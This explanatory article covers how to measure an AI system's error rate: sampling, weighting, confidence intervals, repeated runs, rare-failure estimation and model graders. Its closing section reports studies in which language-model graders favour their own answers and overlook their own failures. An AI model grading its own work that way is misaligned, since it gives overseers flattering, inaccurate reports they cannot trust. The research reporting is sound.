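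Equal allocation suits the insurer's numbers but can do badly elsewhere. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated checks of GPT-5.5's answers to a large multiple-choice test, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points for equal allocation, 2.46 for proportional and 2.41 for Neyman. A simple random sample would have given about 2.8. Most answers fell into a few large strata, so equal allocation put too many labels in the small ones. The model's confidence was often too high, but this didn't bias the estimates because the researchers used it only to sort answers into strata.

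Neyman allocation is also hard to apply because it requires the error rates the insurer is trying to find. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes learning them as labels arrive. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) instead uses the variation in a second model's answers over ten attempts to predict where labels are most needed.

A bad prediction can make the estimate less precise than using no prediction. If the insurer believed that the system got only 0.1% of routine questions wrong, the formula would assign those questions 55 labels instead of 166. The standard error would rise to 1.30 points, higher than for a simple random sample.

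Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same problem in real data. They used automatic scores to allocate labels for 19 question-answering systems and compared the results with proportional allocation. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, fell for 13 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scores implied that nearly all the answers in one stratum were good, so the formula cut that stratum's labels from 25 to five. But people had judged 23% of those answers unsupported by their sources. The researchers recommend starting with proportional allocation.

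A small pilot may not help much. If the insurer checked ten answers of each kind, it would have an 82% chance of finding no errors among the routine ones, in which case the formula would assign that stratum no labels. Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate can also introduce bias, because their results influenced how many further cases the insurer checked. A simpler approach is to start with equal or proportional allocation and use each month's results to plan the next month's sample, with a minimum number of cases from every stratum.

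### Forgetting the weights

The most common mistake with a stratified sample is probably to divide the total errors by the total cases. If the insurer tests 100 cases of each kind, it should expect to find 2, 6, 15 and 30 errors. That is 53 out of 400, or 13.25%, which is the plain average of the four error rates. Weighting each stratum's error rate by its share of the workload gives 5.7%.

An unweighted average of the spreadsheet's "wrong" column will give 13.25%, and nothing about the number will look odd. The insurer should store each case's stratum and weight beside its label so that anyone who uses the data later can calculate the rate correctly.

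A translation study shows how much the weights can matter with real data. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three language models each translate 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Metzger then ranked the 46,479 translations by a rough measure of risk and deliberately checked more of the risky ones.

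| Risk group | Translations | Checked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 49.6% |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 16.8% |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 12.4% |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 10.6% |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 9.4% |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 10.0% |

The sample contained 544 errors in 3,000 translations, or 18.1%. Weighting each group by its size lowered the error rate to 12.2%, and the rate of major errors from 6.9% to 2.9%. The top 500 make up about 1% of all the translations but a sixth of the sample, and they contained almost half of its errors.

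The weights correct for how Metzger chose the translations but not for mistakes in the labels, which three language models assigned by majority vote. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also marked 500 of the translations and found 190 errors, while the models had found 287 in the same set. The 500 weren't a representative selection, so these counts can't be used to correct the 12.2% estimate, but they suggest it is too high.

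### Giving some cases a higher chance of selection

An organization can also give each case its own chance of selection. It then weights each selected case by the inverse of that chance, so a case with a 1 in 50 chance stands for 50 cases:

estimated number of errors = sum over the wrong answers found of 1 / (chance of selection)

Suppose software flags 2,000 of an insurer's 20,000 AI answers as suspicious, and the system got 600 of the flagged answers and 540 of the others wrong. The insurer checks 200 answers from each group, which is one in 10 flagged answers and one in 90 of the others. It would expect to find 60 errors among the flagged answers and 6 among the others. Weighting each error by the number of answers that each check represents gives an estimate of 60 × 10 + 6 × 90 = 1,140 errors, or 5.7%. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Without the weights, the estimate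 would be 66 out of 400, or 16.5%.

Using the flags gives the insurer nearly three times as many errors to learn from as a simple random sample of 400, which would contain about 23. But it hardly improves the estimate of the error rate, with a standard error of 1.13 points compared with 1.16 for the simple random sample.

The gain in precision can be larger when errors are very rare. Dobi and colleagues use this method at Pinterest to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy. Their system has run daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection in each draw is proportional to:

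number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from software that looks for harmful content. The constant gives even an item with a very low score some chance of selection, because the weights can't correct for items that had no chance of being selected. A language model then labels the selected items, and people check some of its labels. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

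The risk score affects which items the system selects, not whether they break the policy. A worse score therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When the researchers weakened the score in a simulation, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, while the confidence intervals became up to 63% wider.

However, relying too heavily on the score is risky. In another simulation, including the score made the intervals about 46% narrower than using views alone, but raising the score to the fourth power made them 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because low-scoring items then had a tiny chance of selection and a huge weight if selected. If the insurer gave some answers a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection and found one error among those it selected, that error would add 10 percentage points to its estimated error rate. Dobi and colleagues therefore track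 the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision.

### Hard cases find faults but don't measure rates

Many organizations keep a collection of hard cases, such as complaints, near misses and questions that staff found interesting. The chance that any given case entered the collection is unknown, so weighting the cases cannot produce an estimate of the error rate.

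OpenAI publishes both kinds of result for GPT-5.5. The model broke the harassment policy 17.8% of the time on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of its replies would break the same policy on a broadly representative set of recent conversations. The first rate is about 300 times the second, partly because the hard prompts concentrate on harassment while the representative set covers everything people ask about. OpenAI warns that error rates on the hard prompts don't represent average traffic.

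Hard cases can even be a poor guide to whether a problem is growing. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of disallowed content whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. They predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time using a random sample of real conversations, compared with 54% using the hard prompts. The random sample was less useful for predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

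A collection built from one system's failures is also unfair to that system. Suppose the insurer collects 100 questions that its current system got wrong and tries them on the rival. The current system scores zero by construction. If the rival gets half of them right, it will look much better, even though its error rate on the whole workload is higher (7.15% compared with 5.7%).

A random sample can easily miss rare, severe errors. The insurer's system makes 40 severe errors a month, and a random sample of 400 cases has a 45% chance of containing none of them. A collection of hard cases lets the insurer test for such errors directly, and test again whenever the vendor changes the model. The insurer can add errors from its random sample to the collection, but it should never add cases from the collection to the random sample.

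## What a small sample can and cannot show

Suppose the insurer checks 100 of its AI system's answers, picked at random, and finds 5 wrong. Its best estimate of the local error rate is 5%. But a different random 100 could plausibly have contained 2 errors or 10, so the insurer also needs a confidence interval. The usual method for calculating one is unreliable when there are few errors.

### The textbook interval and two better ones

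Most textbooks give this 95% interval for a proportion:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of wrong answers in the sample and n is the number of answers checked. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that approximately describes averages of many independent results. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong, the interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%.

With 1 error in 100 answers, the interval runs from −1% to 3%, although an error rate cannot be negative. With no errors, p and the width of the interval are both zero, so the insurer would have to conclude from 100 answers that its system never makes a mistake.

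Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often 95% confidence intervals miss the true accuracy rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the textbook intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

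Averaged over all accuracy rates, the textbook interval misses the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and it misses more often when errors are rare. If the insurer's true error rate were 1%, about 37% of samples of 100 would contain no errors, and the interval would contain the true rate only 63% of the time. At the actual rate of 5.7%, the interval contains the true rate 92% of the time, and nearly all the misses come from samples with two errors or fewer, which make the system look better than it is.

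Two other intervals came close to 95% even in small simulated tests. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 5 errors in 100:

1. p + z²/2n = 0.05 + 0.0192 = 0.0692
2. z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) = 1.96 × √(0.000475 + 0.000096) = 0.0468
3. Dividing both by 1 + z²/n = 1.0384 gives 0.0666 ± 0.0451, or 2.2% to 11.2%.

This interval rightly extends further above 5% than below it. A system with a true error rate of 0.7%, the bottom of the textbook interval, would make five or more errors in fewer than one test in 1,000. But a system with a true rate of 10%, above the top of the textbook interval, would make five or fewer in about one test in 17.

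The Bayesian interval begins with the assumption that every error rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, then updates it with the results. The updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution:

Beta(wrong answers + 1, right answers + 1)

The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. For 5 errors in 100, the distribution is Beta(6, 96), and the interval is again about 2.2% to 11.2%. A spreadsheet can calculate both ends with its inverse Beta function. If the insurer accepts the starting assumption, it can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of being in this range, a claim that a confidence interval doesn't justify.

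Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook interval works with thousands of cases. For 114 errors in 2,000 cases, it runs from 4.7% to 6.7%, and the Wilson interval runs from 4.8% to 6.8%. They still recommend the better intervals, because these are just as easy to calculate and nobody can say exactly how many cases the textbook one needs.

A stratified sample has the same weakness, because a stratum in which no errors are found adds nothing to the calculated variance. If the insurer checks 100 routine answers, which have a true error rate of 2%, it has a 13% chance of finding no errors. It can avoid the problem by drawing a random value from each stratum's Beta distribution, weighting the values by the strata's shares of the workload, adding them up, repeating this thousands of times, and taking the middle 95% of the totals.

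### When the sample contains no errors

A clean sample doesn't show that the error rate is zero, but it does put a limit on it. If the true rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

100 cases without an error are still consistent with an error rate of almost 3%, which would mean nearly 600 wrong answers a month. The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 3.7%, because it splits the 5% risk of being wrong between its two ends, while the 3% bound puts all of that risk on one side.

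To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the insurer needs a random sample of 299 cases with no errors. If a random sample of 400 answers happens to contain none of the month's 40 severe errors, the 95% upper bound on the severe error rate is still about 0.75%, or 150 severe errors a month.

Requiring a perfect score also fails many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. The insurer can instead allow an error or two and check more cases. This table gives the number of cases needed to rule out a given error rate with 95% confidence:

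| Error rate to rule out | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The insurer has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it checks 299 cases, finds one error and then extends the test to 473, the system gets a second chance to pass, and the risk of approving a bad system rises above 5%.

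Measuring an error rate usually takes more cases than ruling out a high one. To measure a rate of about 5.7%, the insurer needs about 230 random cases for a margin of 3 percentage points, 520 for 2 points, and 2,070 for 1 point, since halving the margin takes four times as many cases. If it uses its 400 monthly labels on a simple random sample and finds 23 errors, the Wilson interval runs from 3.9% to 8.5%, or roughly 770 to 1,700 wrong answers a month. This sample is enough to show that the vendor's 2.4% doesn't apply to the insurer's workload, but not to detect a one-point change from month to month.

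### Related cases count for less

These formulas treat every case as a separate piece of evidence. But a system that misreads a policy document may get every question about it wrong, and one misunderstanding early in a conversation can make later answers wrong too. The insurer therefore learns less from checking several answers in the same conversation than from checking the same number of unrelated answers.

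Suppose it picks 100 conversations at random, marks all four answers in each, and finds 24 errors among the 400 answers, or 6%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for the clustered standard error, which allows for such groups. It can be written as:

clustered standard error = √(sum over conversations of (wrong answers found − wrong answers expected)²) / n

The expected number of errors in each conversation is 4 × 6% = 0.24. If the 24 errors came from 12 of the 100 conversations, with two errors in each, the squared differences from the expected number add up to 12 × (2 − 0.24)² + 88 × (0 − 0.24)² = 42.24. The square root of this sum is 6.5, and dividing that by 400 gives a standard error of 1.62 percentage points.

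| Calculation | Standard error | Equivalent number of unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the conversations | 1.19 points | 400 |
| 12 conversations with two errors each | 1.62 points | 214 |
| 6 conversations with four errors each | 2.37 points | 100 |

In the last row, every conversation is either all right or all wrong, so reading the other three answers tells the insurer nothing new.

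The effect can be larger on real tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* compared the two calculations for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Allowing for groups multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H, which asks a few questions about each reading passage, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same math problems in several languages. The factor was 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, so the result was only about as precise as one from a ninth as many independent questions.

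The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every size they tried.

The insurer can avoid the problem for the month it is measuring by picking single answers at random from the whole list. However, a marker often has to read the whole conversation to judge one answer, so marking the other three may take little extra time. Marking all four is worthwhile if it takes less time than marking enough unrelated answers to get an equally precise estimate. With errors grouped as in the table's middle row, the 400 answers from 100 conversations give as precise an estimate as 214 unrelated answers, which would require reading about 214 conversations.

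### Answers that change from one run to the next

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Some developers let customers lower the "temperature", a setting that controls this randomness, but even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Small rounding differences, which depend on how busy the developer's servers are, can change a word and everything after it.

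Keller and colleagues at NIST separated this variation from differences between questions. They applied a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks from one benchmark, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. Their results on any single question were more consistent in the table task than in the logic task, but they varied more from one question to another.

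This difference matters to a deployer even when the error rates are equal. If the insurer's system always fails on the same 5.7% of questions, staff may be able to recognize those questions and answer them instead, which they can't do if the system has a 5.7% chance of failing on any question. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument for running each test question several times, since one run can't distinguish the two cases.

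Keller and colleagues' model also gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than a simple average did, but it depends on more assumptions. It also needs more data per question, because an insurer with one system and one answer per question can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a hard question or from chance. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the model's difficulty estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, so the insurer's staff may be poor judges of which questions will be hard for its system.

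Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency directly. They had 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempt each task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. The tasks came from GAIA, a test of general assistance such as searching the web and reading files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. For each task they calculated:

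outcome consistency = (2 × share of runs that succeeded − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if four of the five have the same result and 0.04 if three do. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83 for that model. On GAIA, Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* reports 71.5% accuracy and a consistency of 0.70 for one agent, and 74.7% and 0.64 for another. A model would get a consistency score of 0.64 if it produced its usual result on each task nine times in ten. The more accurate agent was less consistent, and Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They tested only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each.

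Some tests' scores vary more between runs than others. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that agents' scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted. They warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise. But when *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) ran a test three times on agents that use images and software tools, the standard deviation between runs was only 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6, and the same model scored higher each time. Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well, so an organization should repeat its own test before assuming that its results are this stable.

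If the insurer grades answers that customers have already received, variation between runs adds no uncertainty to that month's error rate, because those answers will not change. In a test before launch, each result depends on both the question and the run, and an interval based on one run of each randomly chosen question already accounts for both.

### When to buy more cases and when to buy more runs

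The insurer could run 80 questions five times each and mark all 400 answers, but it can't treat them as 400 cases. With K runs of each question, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the variance of the average as:

variance = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / number of questions

Extra runs shrink only the part within questions. Suppose the insurer's variance is half between questions and half within them.

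| Test | Answers to mark | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 questions, one run each | 80 | 2.59 points |
| 80 questions, five runs each | 400 | 2.01 points |
| 80 questions, unlimited runs | unlimited | 1.83 points |
| 400 questions, one run each | 400 | 1.16 points |

If the insurer treated five runs of each of the 80 questions as 400 separate cases, it would report a standard error of 1.16 points when the real one is 2.01.

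For a fixed number of labels, new questions always reduce the variance at least as much as repeated runs of the same questions. More runs make sense when new questions are scarce, such as when the insurer has only 30 past cases of a rare type of claim, or when a program can mark the answers with almost no effort. Repeated runs are also the only way to find out whether the system fails on the same questions each time. Two to five runs usually give most of the benefit. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* where the system's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

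The insurer shouldn't lower the temperature just to make a test more stable. The tested system would then differ from the one customers use, and its error rate could differ too. It might always get right the questions it usually gets right, and always get wrong those it usually gets wrong. That would remove the variation between runs of the same question but increase the variation between questions, which extra runs can't reduce.

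### Uncertainty that more tasks cannot remove

Adding test questions reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) showed how little this can help in public rankings of AI agents. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. The paper analysed 22 benchmarks and measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. A reliability of 1 means the ranking contains no noise.

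Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model with a particular scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 on the nine benchmarks they studied most closely. Rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities of only 0.148 to 0.841, because a model that did well with one scaffold could do badly with another. In simplified form:

reliability of a model ranking = M / (M + T / tasks + S / scaffolds + R / (tasks × scaffolds))

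M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. T measures how much the models' relative results depend on the task, S measures how much they depend on the scaffold, and R is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and R towards zero but leaves S / scaffolds unchanged. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

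Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability much more, from about 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are uncertain because most benchmarks had results for only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also found that the scores were much less reliable than the rankings.

An insurer buying a finished system can be somewhat reassured by the high figures for complete systems. But if it plans to connect a model to its own software, a ranking based on other scaffolds may not apply, however many tasks the benchmark contains. The insurer would learn more by trying two or three models in that software.

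### Comparing two systems on the same cases

When the insurer compares its current system with the rival, it should give both the same questions. Otherwise, one system could look worse because its sample happened to contain more questions that are hard for any system.

Suppose both systems answer the same 400 randomly chosen questions.

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current system right | 363 | 14 |
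| Current system wrong | 8 | 15 |

The current system gets 23 wrong and the rival 29, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the insurer ignores the pairing, the standard error of this difference is 1.74 points. A paired comparison instead scores each question by the difference between the two results:

standard error of the difference = √((share with different results − difference²) / n)

In this example, the standard error of the paired difference is √((22/400 − 0.015²) / 400), or 1.17 points. Pairing makes the comparison as precise as an unpaired one with more than twice as many questions. The gain depends on how often the two systems fail on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and found that similar models tend to do similarly on each question, so pairing can greatly reduce the noise.

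Even so, the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 3.8 points, and the insurer can't tell which system is better. Only the 22 questions on which the systems differ help in choosing between them, and they split 14 to 8. If the systems were equally good, each of those questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. This calculation, an exact form of McNemar's test, needs no normal approximation, which is an advantage here because Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual paired intervals were also too narrow on small tests.

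The insurer can estimate in advance how many questions it needs:

number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired differences / (difference to detect)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false finding at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The true difference between the two systems is 1.45 points, so the insurer would need about 2,050 questions, each with two answers to mark. Without pairing, it would need about 4,500 questions for each system. At 400 labels a month, even the paired comparison would take ten months. The insurer would do better to compare the systems on severe errors or on the kinds of question where they differ most. On scanned and foreign-language documents, the systems' error rates are 30% and 50%, so the 20-point difference would probably show up within 100 documents.

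### Looking at many groups at once

Once the insurer has its results, someone will want to see them broken down by product, branch, language and week. Each group is much smaller than the whole sample, and the more groups people look at, the more likely they are to find one that looks bad by chance.

Suppose the insurer spreads its 400 labels evenly over 20 products, with 20 answers each, and the true error rate is 5.7% for every product. About six of the products would show no errors at all, and there is a 39% chance that at least one would show a rate of 20% or more. A manager could then spend weeks investigating a problem that doesn't exist. The samples with no errors would prove little either, because 20 answers without an error are consistent with a true rate of up to 14%.

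If the insurer applies a test with a 5% chance of a false finding to 20 unrelated groups, it has a 64% chance of at least one false finding. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of groups. For 20 groups, each confidence interval then extends 3.02 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which makes it about 50% wider. *evalci* (2026), a Python package for analysing language model tests, includes corrections for multiple comparisons, along with clustered and paired calculations.

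The correction makes real problems harder to find as well, so the insurer shouldn't spread its labels over groups it doesn't plan to treat differently. It can choose a few groups in advance, such as its four kinds of question, and give each enough labels. If another group looks bad, the insurer can check a fresh random sample from that group. The cases that first raised the suspicion can't confirm it, because the insurer picked the group for its bad results.

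### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures matter even if they happen only once in 100,000 answers. To rule out such a rate, the insurer would have to check about 300,000 cases, 15 times its monthly workload, and find no failures. Developers have the same difficulty when they train a model to avoid a dangerous behaviour. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test in which o4-mini showed no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 attempts. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%.

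Their method makes the failure common enough to count and then works back to the original rate. It applies to a model that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, to make a particular failure rarer. The fine-tuning changed the probability of each possible next token, and ALE uses the difference between the two versions in three steps:

1. Amplify. ALE reverses the change that fine-tuning made and continues past the earlier version. On its scale, the fine-tuned model is at −1, the earlier version is at 0, and higher numbers make the failure more common.
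2. Locate. It generates outputs at several points on the scale and measures how far their probabilities have moved from the earlier version's. This needs no labels. It uses the results to pick a point where failures should be frequent but where the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a straight line.
3. Estimate. It generates and labels about 1,000 outputs at that point and counts the failures. The token probabilities of the failed outputs show how steeply the rate is changing, and ALE extends that line back to 0 and −1.

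In the paper's main example, the open model Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares two secret values. It fails if it uses an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about them. At 4.5 on the scale, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed. If each step back divided the failure rate by five, the rate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 steps back, would be about 1.7 in 100,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of outputs. At rates down to a few in 100,000, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three. If the estimate is 3 in 100,000, the true rate could therefore easily be 1 or 9 in 100,000, which is precise enough to tell a rare failure from a very rare one. A few estimates were further off. On longer pieces of code, one was about an eighth of the counted rate and another was five times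 too high. The method assumes a straight line back to the original model, but the line may bend. Researchers can partly check this by using the labelled outputs to estimate the bend at the point where they measured, and to calculate a second failure rate that doesn't assume a straight line. But they can't tell from these outputs how the line behaves all the way back, and the second estimate can miss kinds of failure that the amplified model rarely produces. All the tests used versions of Qwen3-8B on short programming tasks.

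Most deployers can't use ALE themselves because it needs the full list of next-token probabilities from both versions of the model at every step. Rabanser and colleagues note that customers who use models such as GPT-4 or Claude through the developer's interface don't get this information. The insurer's vendor, or the developer that supplies the vendor, might be able to run the method. But the result would still only describe how often the model fails when it answers particular prompts repeatedly, and the insurer's customers all ask different questions.

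The insurer can only check cases directly. To rule out a severe error rate of 0.1%, or 20 severe errors a month, it would need to check 2,995 cases and find no severe errors. At 400 labels a month, that would take seven and a half months, and the result would hold only if the system and the questions stayed much the same throughout.

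## How a language model used as grader distorts the error rate

The insurer's staff can label 400 answers a month, but a model grader can mark all 20,000. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that labelling with a language model took about a fifteenth of the time of human review alone and cost less than a tenth as much. Marking every answer also removes random sampling error, but not the bias from the grader's mistakes.

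### What the grader sees and returns

The grader's prompt contains the customer's question, the system's answer and the marking guide. The insurer can add a reference answer written by staff or the policy clause that settles the question. Without either, the grader has to work out the right answer from what it learned in training.

The grader then returns a verdict. Pinterest's grader gives a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Other graders give a score from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two answers. Picking the better answer can rank two systems but can't show how often either is wrong, so the insurer needs a verdict of right or wrong on each answer. Much of the research on grader bias uses pairs of answers, so it is better evidence of what biases a grader than of how much that bias would change an error rate.

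### From the true error rate to the reported one

The detection rate is the share of truly wrong answers that the grader marks wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of truly right answers that it marks wrong. Together they determine the error rate it reports:

reported error rate = true error rate × detection rate + true accuracy × false-alarm rate

Suppose the insurer's grader has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

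| | Grader marks wrong | Grader marks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 912 | 228 | 1,140 |
| Right answers | 943 | 17,917 | 18,860 |
| All answers | 1,855 | 18,145 | 20,000 |

The grader marks 9.3% of the answers as wrong, but the true error rate is 5.7%. More than half of the answers it marks as wrong are correct.

Raising the grader's detection rate would move the reported error rate further from the true one. At 90% detection, the reported rate would be 9.8%, whereas halving the false alarms would lower it to 6.9%. False alarms matter more because there are over 16 right answers for every wrong one, and this imbalance grows as errors become rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to content that breaks a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the reported violations false. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to keep false alarms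 as low as possible while still detecting enough violations.

The distortion also varies within the workload. If the grader has the same detection and false-alarm rates on every kind of question, it reports these figures:

| Kind of question | True error rate | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine policy questions | 2% | 6.5% |
| Claims calculations | 6% | 9.5% |
| Coverage disputes | 15% | 16.3% |
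| Scanned or foreign-language documents | 30% | 27.5% |

The language model grader reports too many errors when they are rare and too few when they are common. At a true error rate of 20%, its missed errors and false alarms would cancel out.

The formula can also be written with Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

reported error rate = false-alarm rate + J × true error rate

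J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. The insurer's grader has a J of 0.75, so it shrinks every difference in error rate between systems to three-quarters of its true size. The rival system's error rate is 1.45 points higher than the current system's (7.15% against 5.7%), but the gap measured with the grader is 1.09 points.

This assumes that the grader is equally reliable on both systems' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two graders mark two small models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In biology, the graders' J was 0.09 and 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.38 and 0.53 on the other's. Differences like these can reverse a comparison. If the insurer's grader wrongly marked only 3% of the rival's correct answers as errors, the measured error rates would be 8.5% for the rival and 9.3% for the current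 system, and the insurer would buy the rival even though it is worse.

### Why 94% agreement can mean nothing

People often justify using a grader by reporting how often it agrees with human markers. The insurer's grader agrees with accurate human labels on 94.1% of answers. A program that marks every answer correct agrees on 94.3%, but it reports an error rate of zero. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.58 for the grader and 0 for the program.

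Even a grader that reads the answers can agree with people and still give a misleading error rate. *Beyond Case Law* compared a model grader with human markers on answers to questions about statutes.

| Share of all answers | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that people and the grader agreed on 88.3% of answers, but people found 28.0% of the answers wrong and the grader found 37.9% wrong. The grader rejected 97% of the answers that people found wrong and 15% of those they found correct, partly because it rejected answers that were accurate but not fully specified. If the insurer's grader were this strict, it would report an error rate of about 20%.

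### Order, length and style

Early graders often preferred whichever answer came first, but the leading models have nearly lost this bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of two answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the prompt unchanged. The difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 37 and 21 for two older models. Cheaper graders can still have the problem. The study also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text, and the order of the answers biased all eight. An organization that compares pairs can ask for a verdict in both orders, and one that grades single answers avoids the problem.

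Style still affects how models grade. The same tests used pairs of correct answers in which one was clearer. When the researchers padded an answer or rewrote it in an emotional tone, the five 2026 models' accuracy at picking the clearer one fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so part of the drop may be justified.

The evidence on length is mixed. All five 2026 models marked down padding, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that longer answers ranked higher. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Completeness was one of the criteria, so some of that gain may have been deserved. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no relation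 between length and verdict across 21 graders on general chat questions. The insurer could test its own grader by shortening some correct answers without removing anything important and checking whether the verdicts change.

### Favouring answers like its own

In Ansari and colleagues' study, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked those same answers, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts hid which model had written each answer. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the effect, so the models were probably responding to familiar style or reasoning. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which rankings were right.

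Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program could check whether an output met each criterion, such as avoiding commas or passing a code test. Some graders were over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the output was their own. On code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models, although it rarely overlooked any failures.

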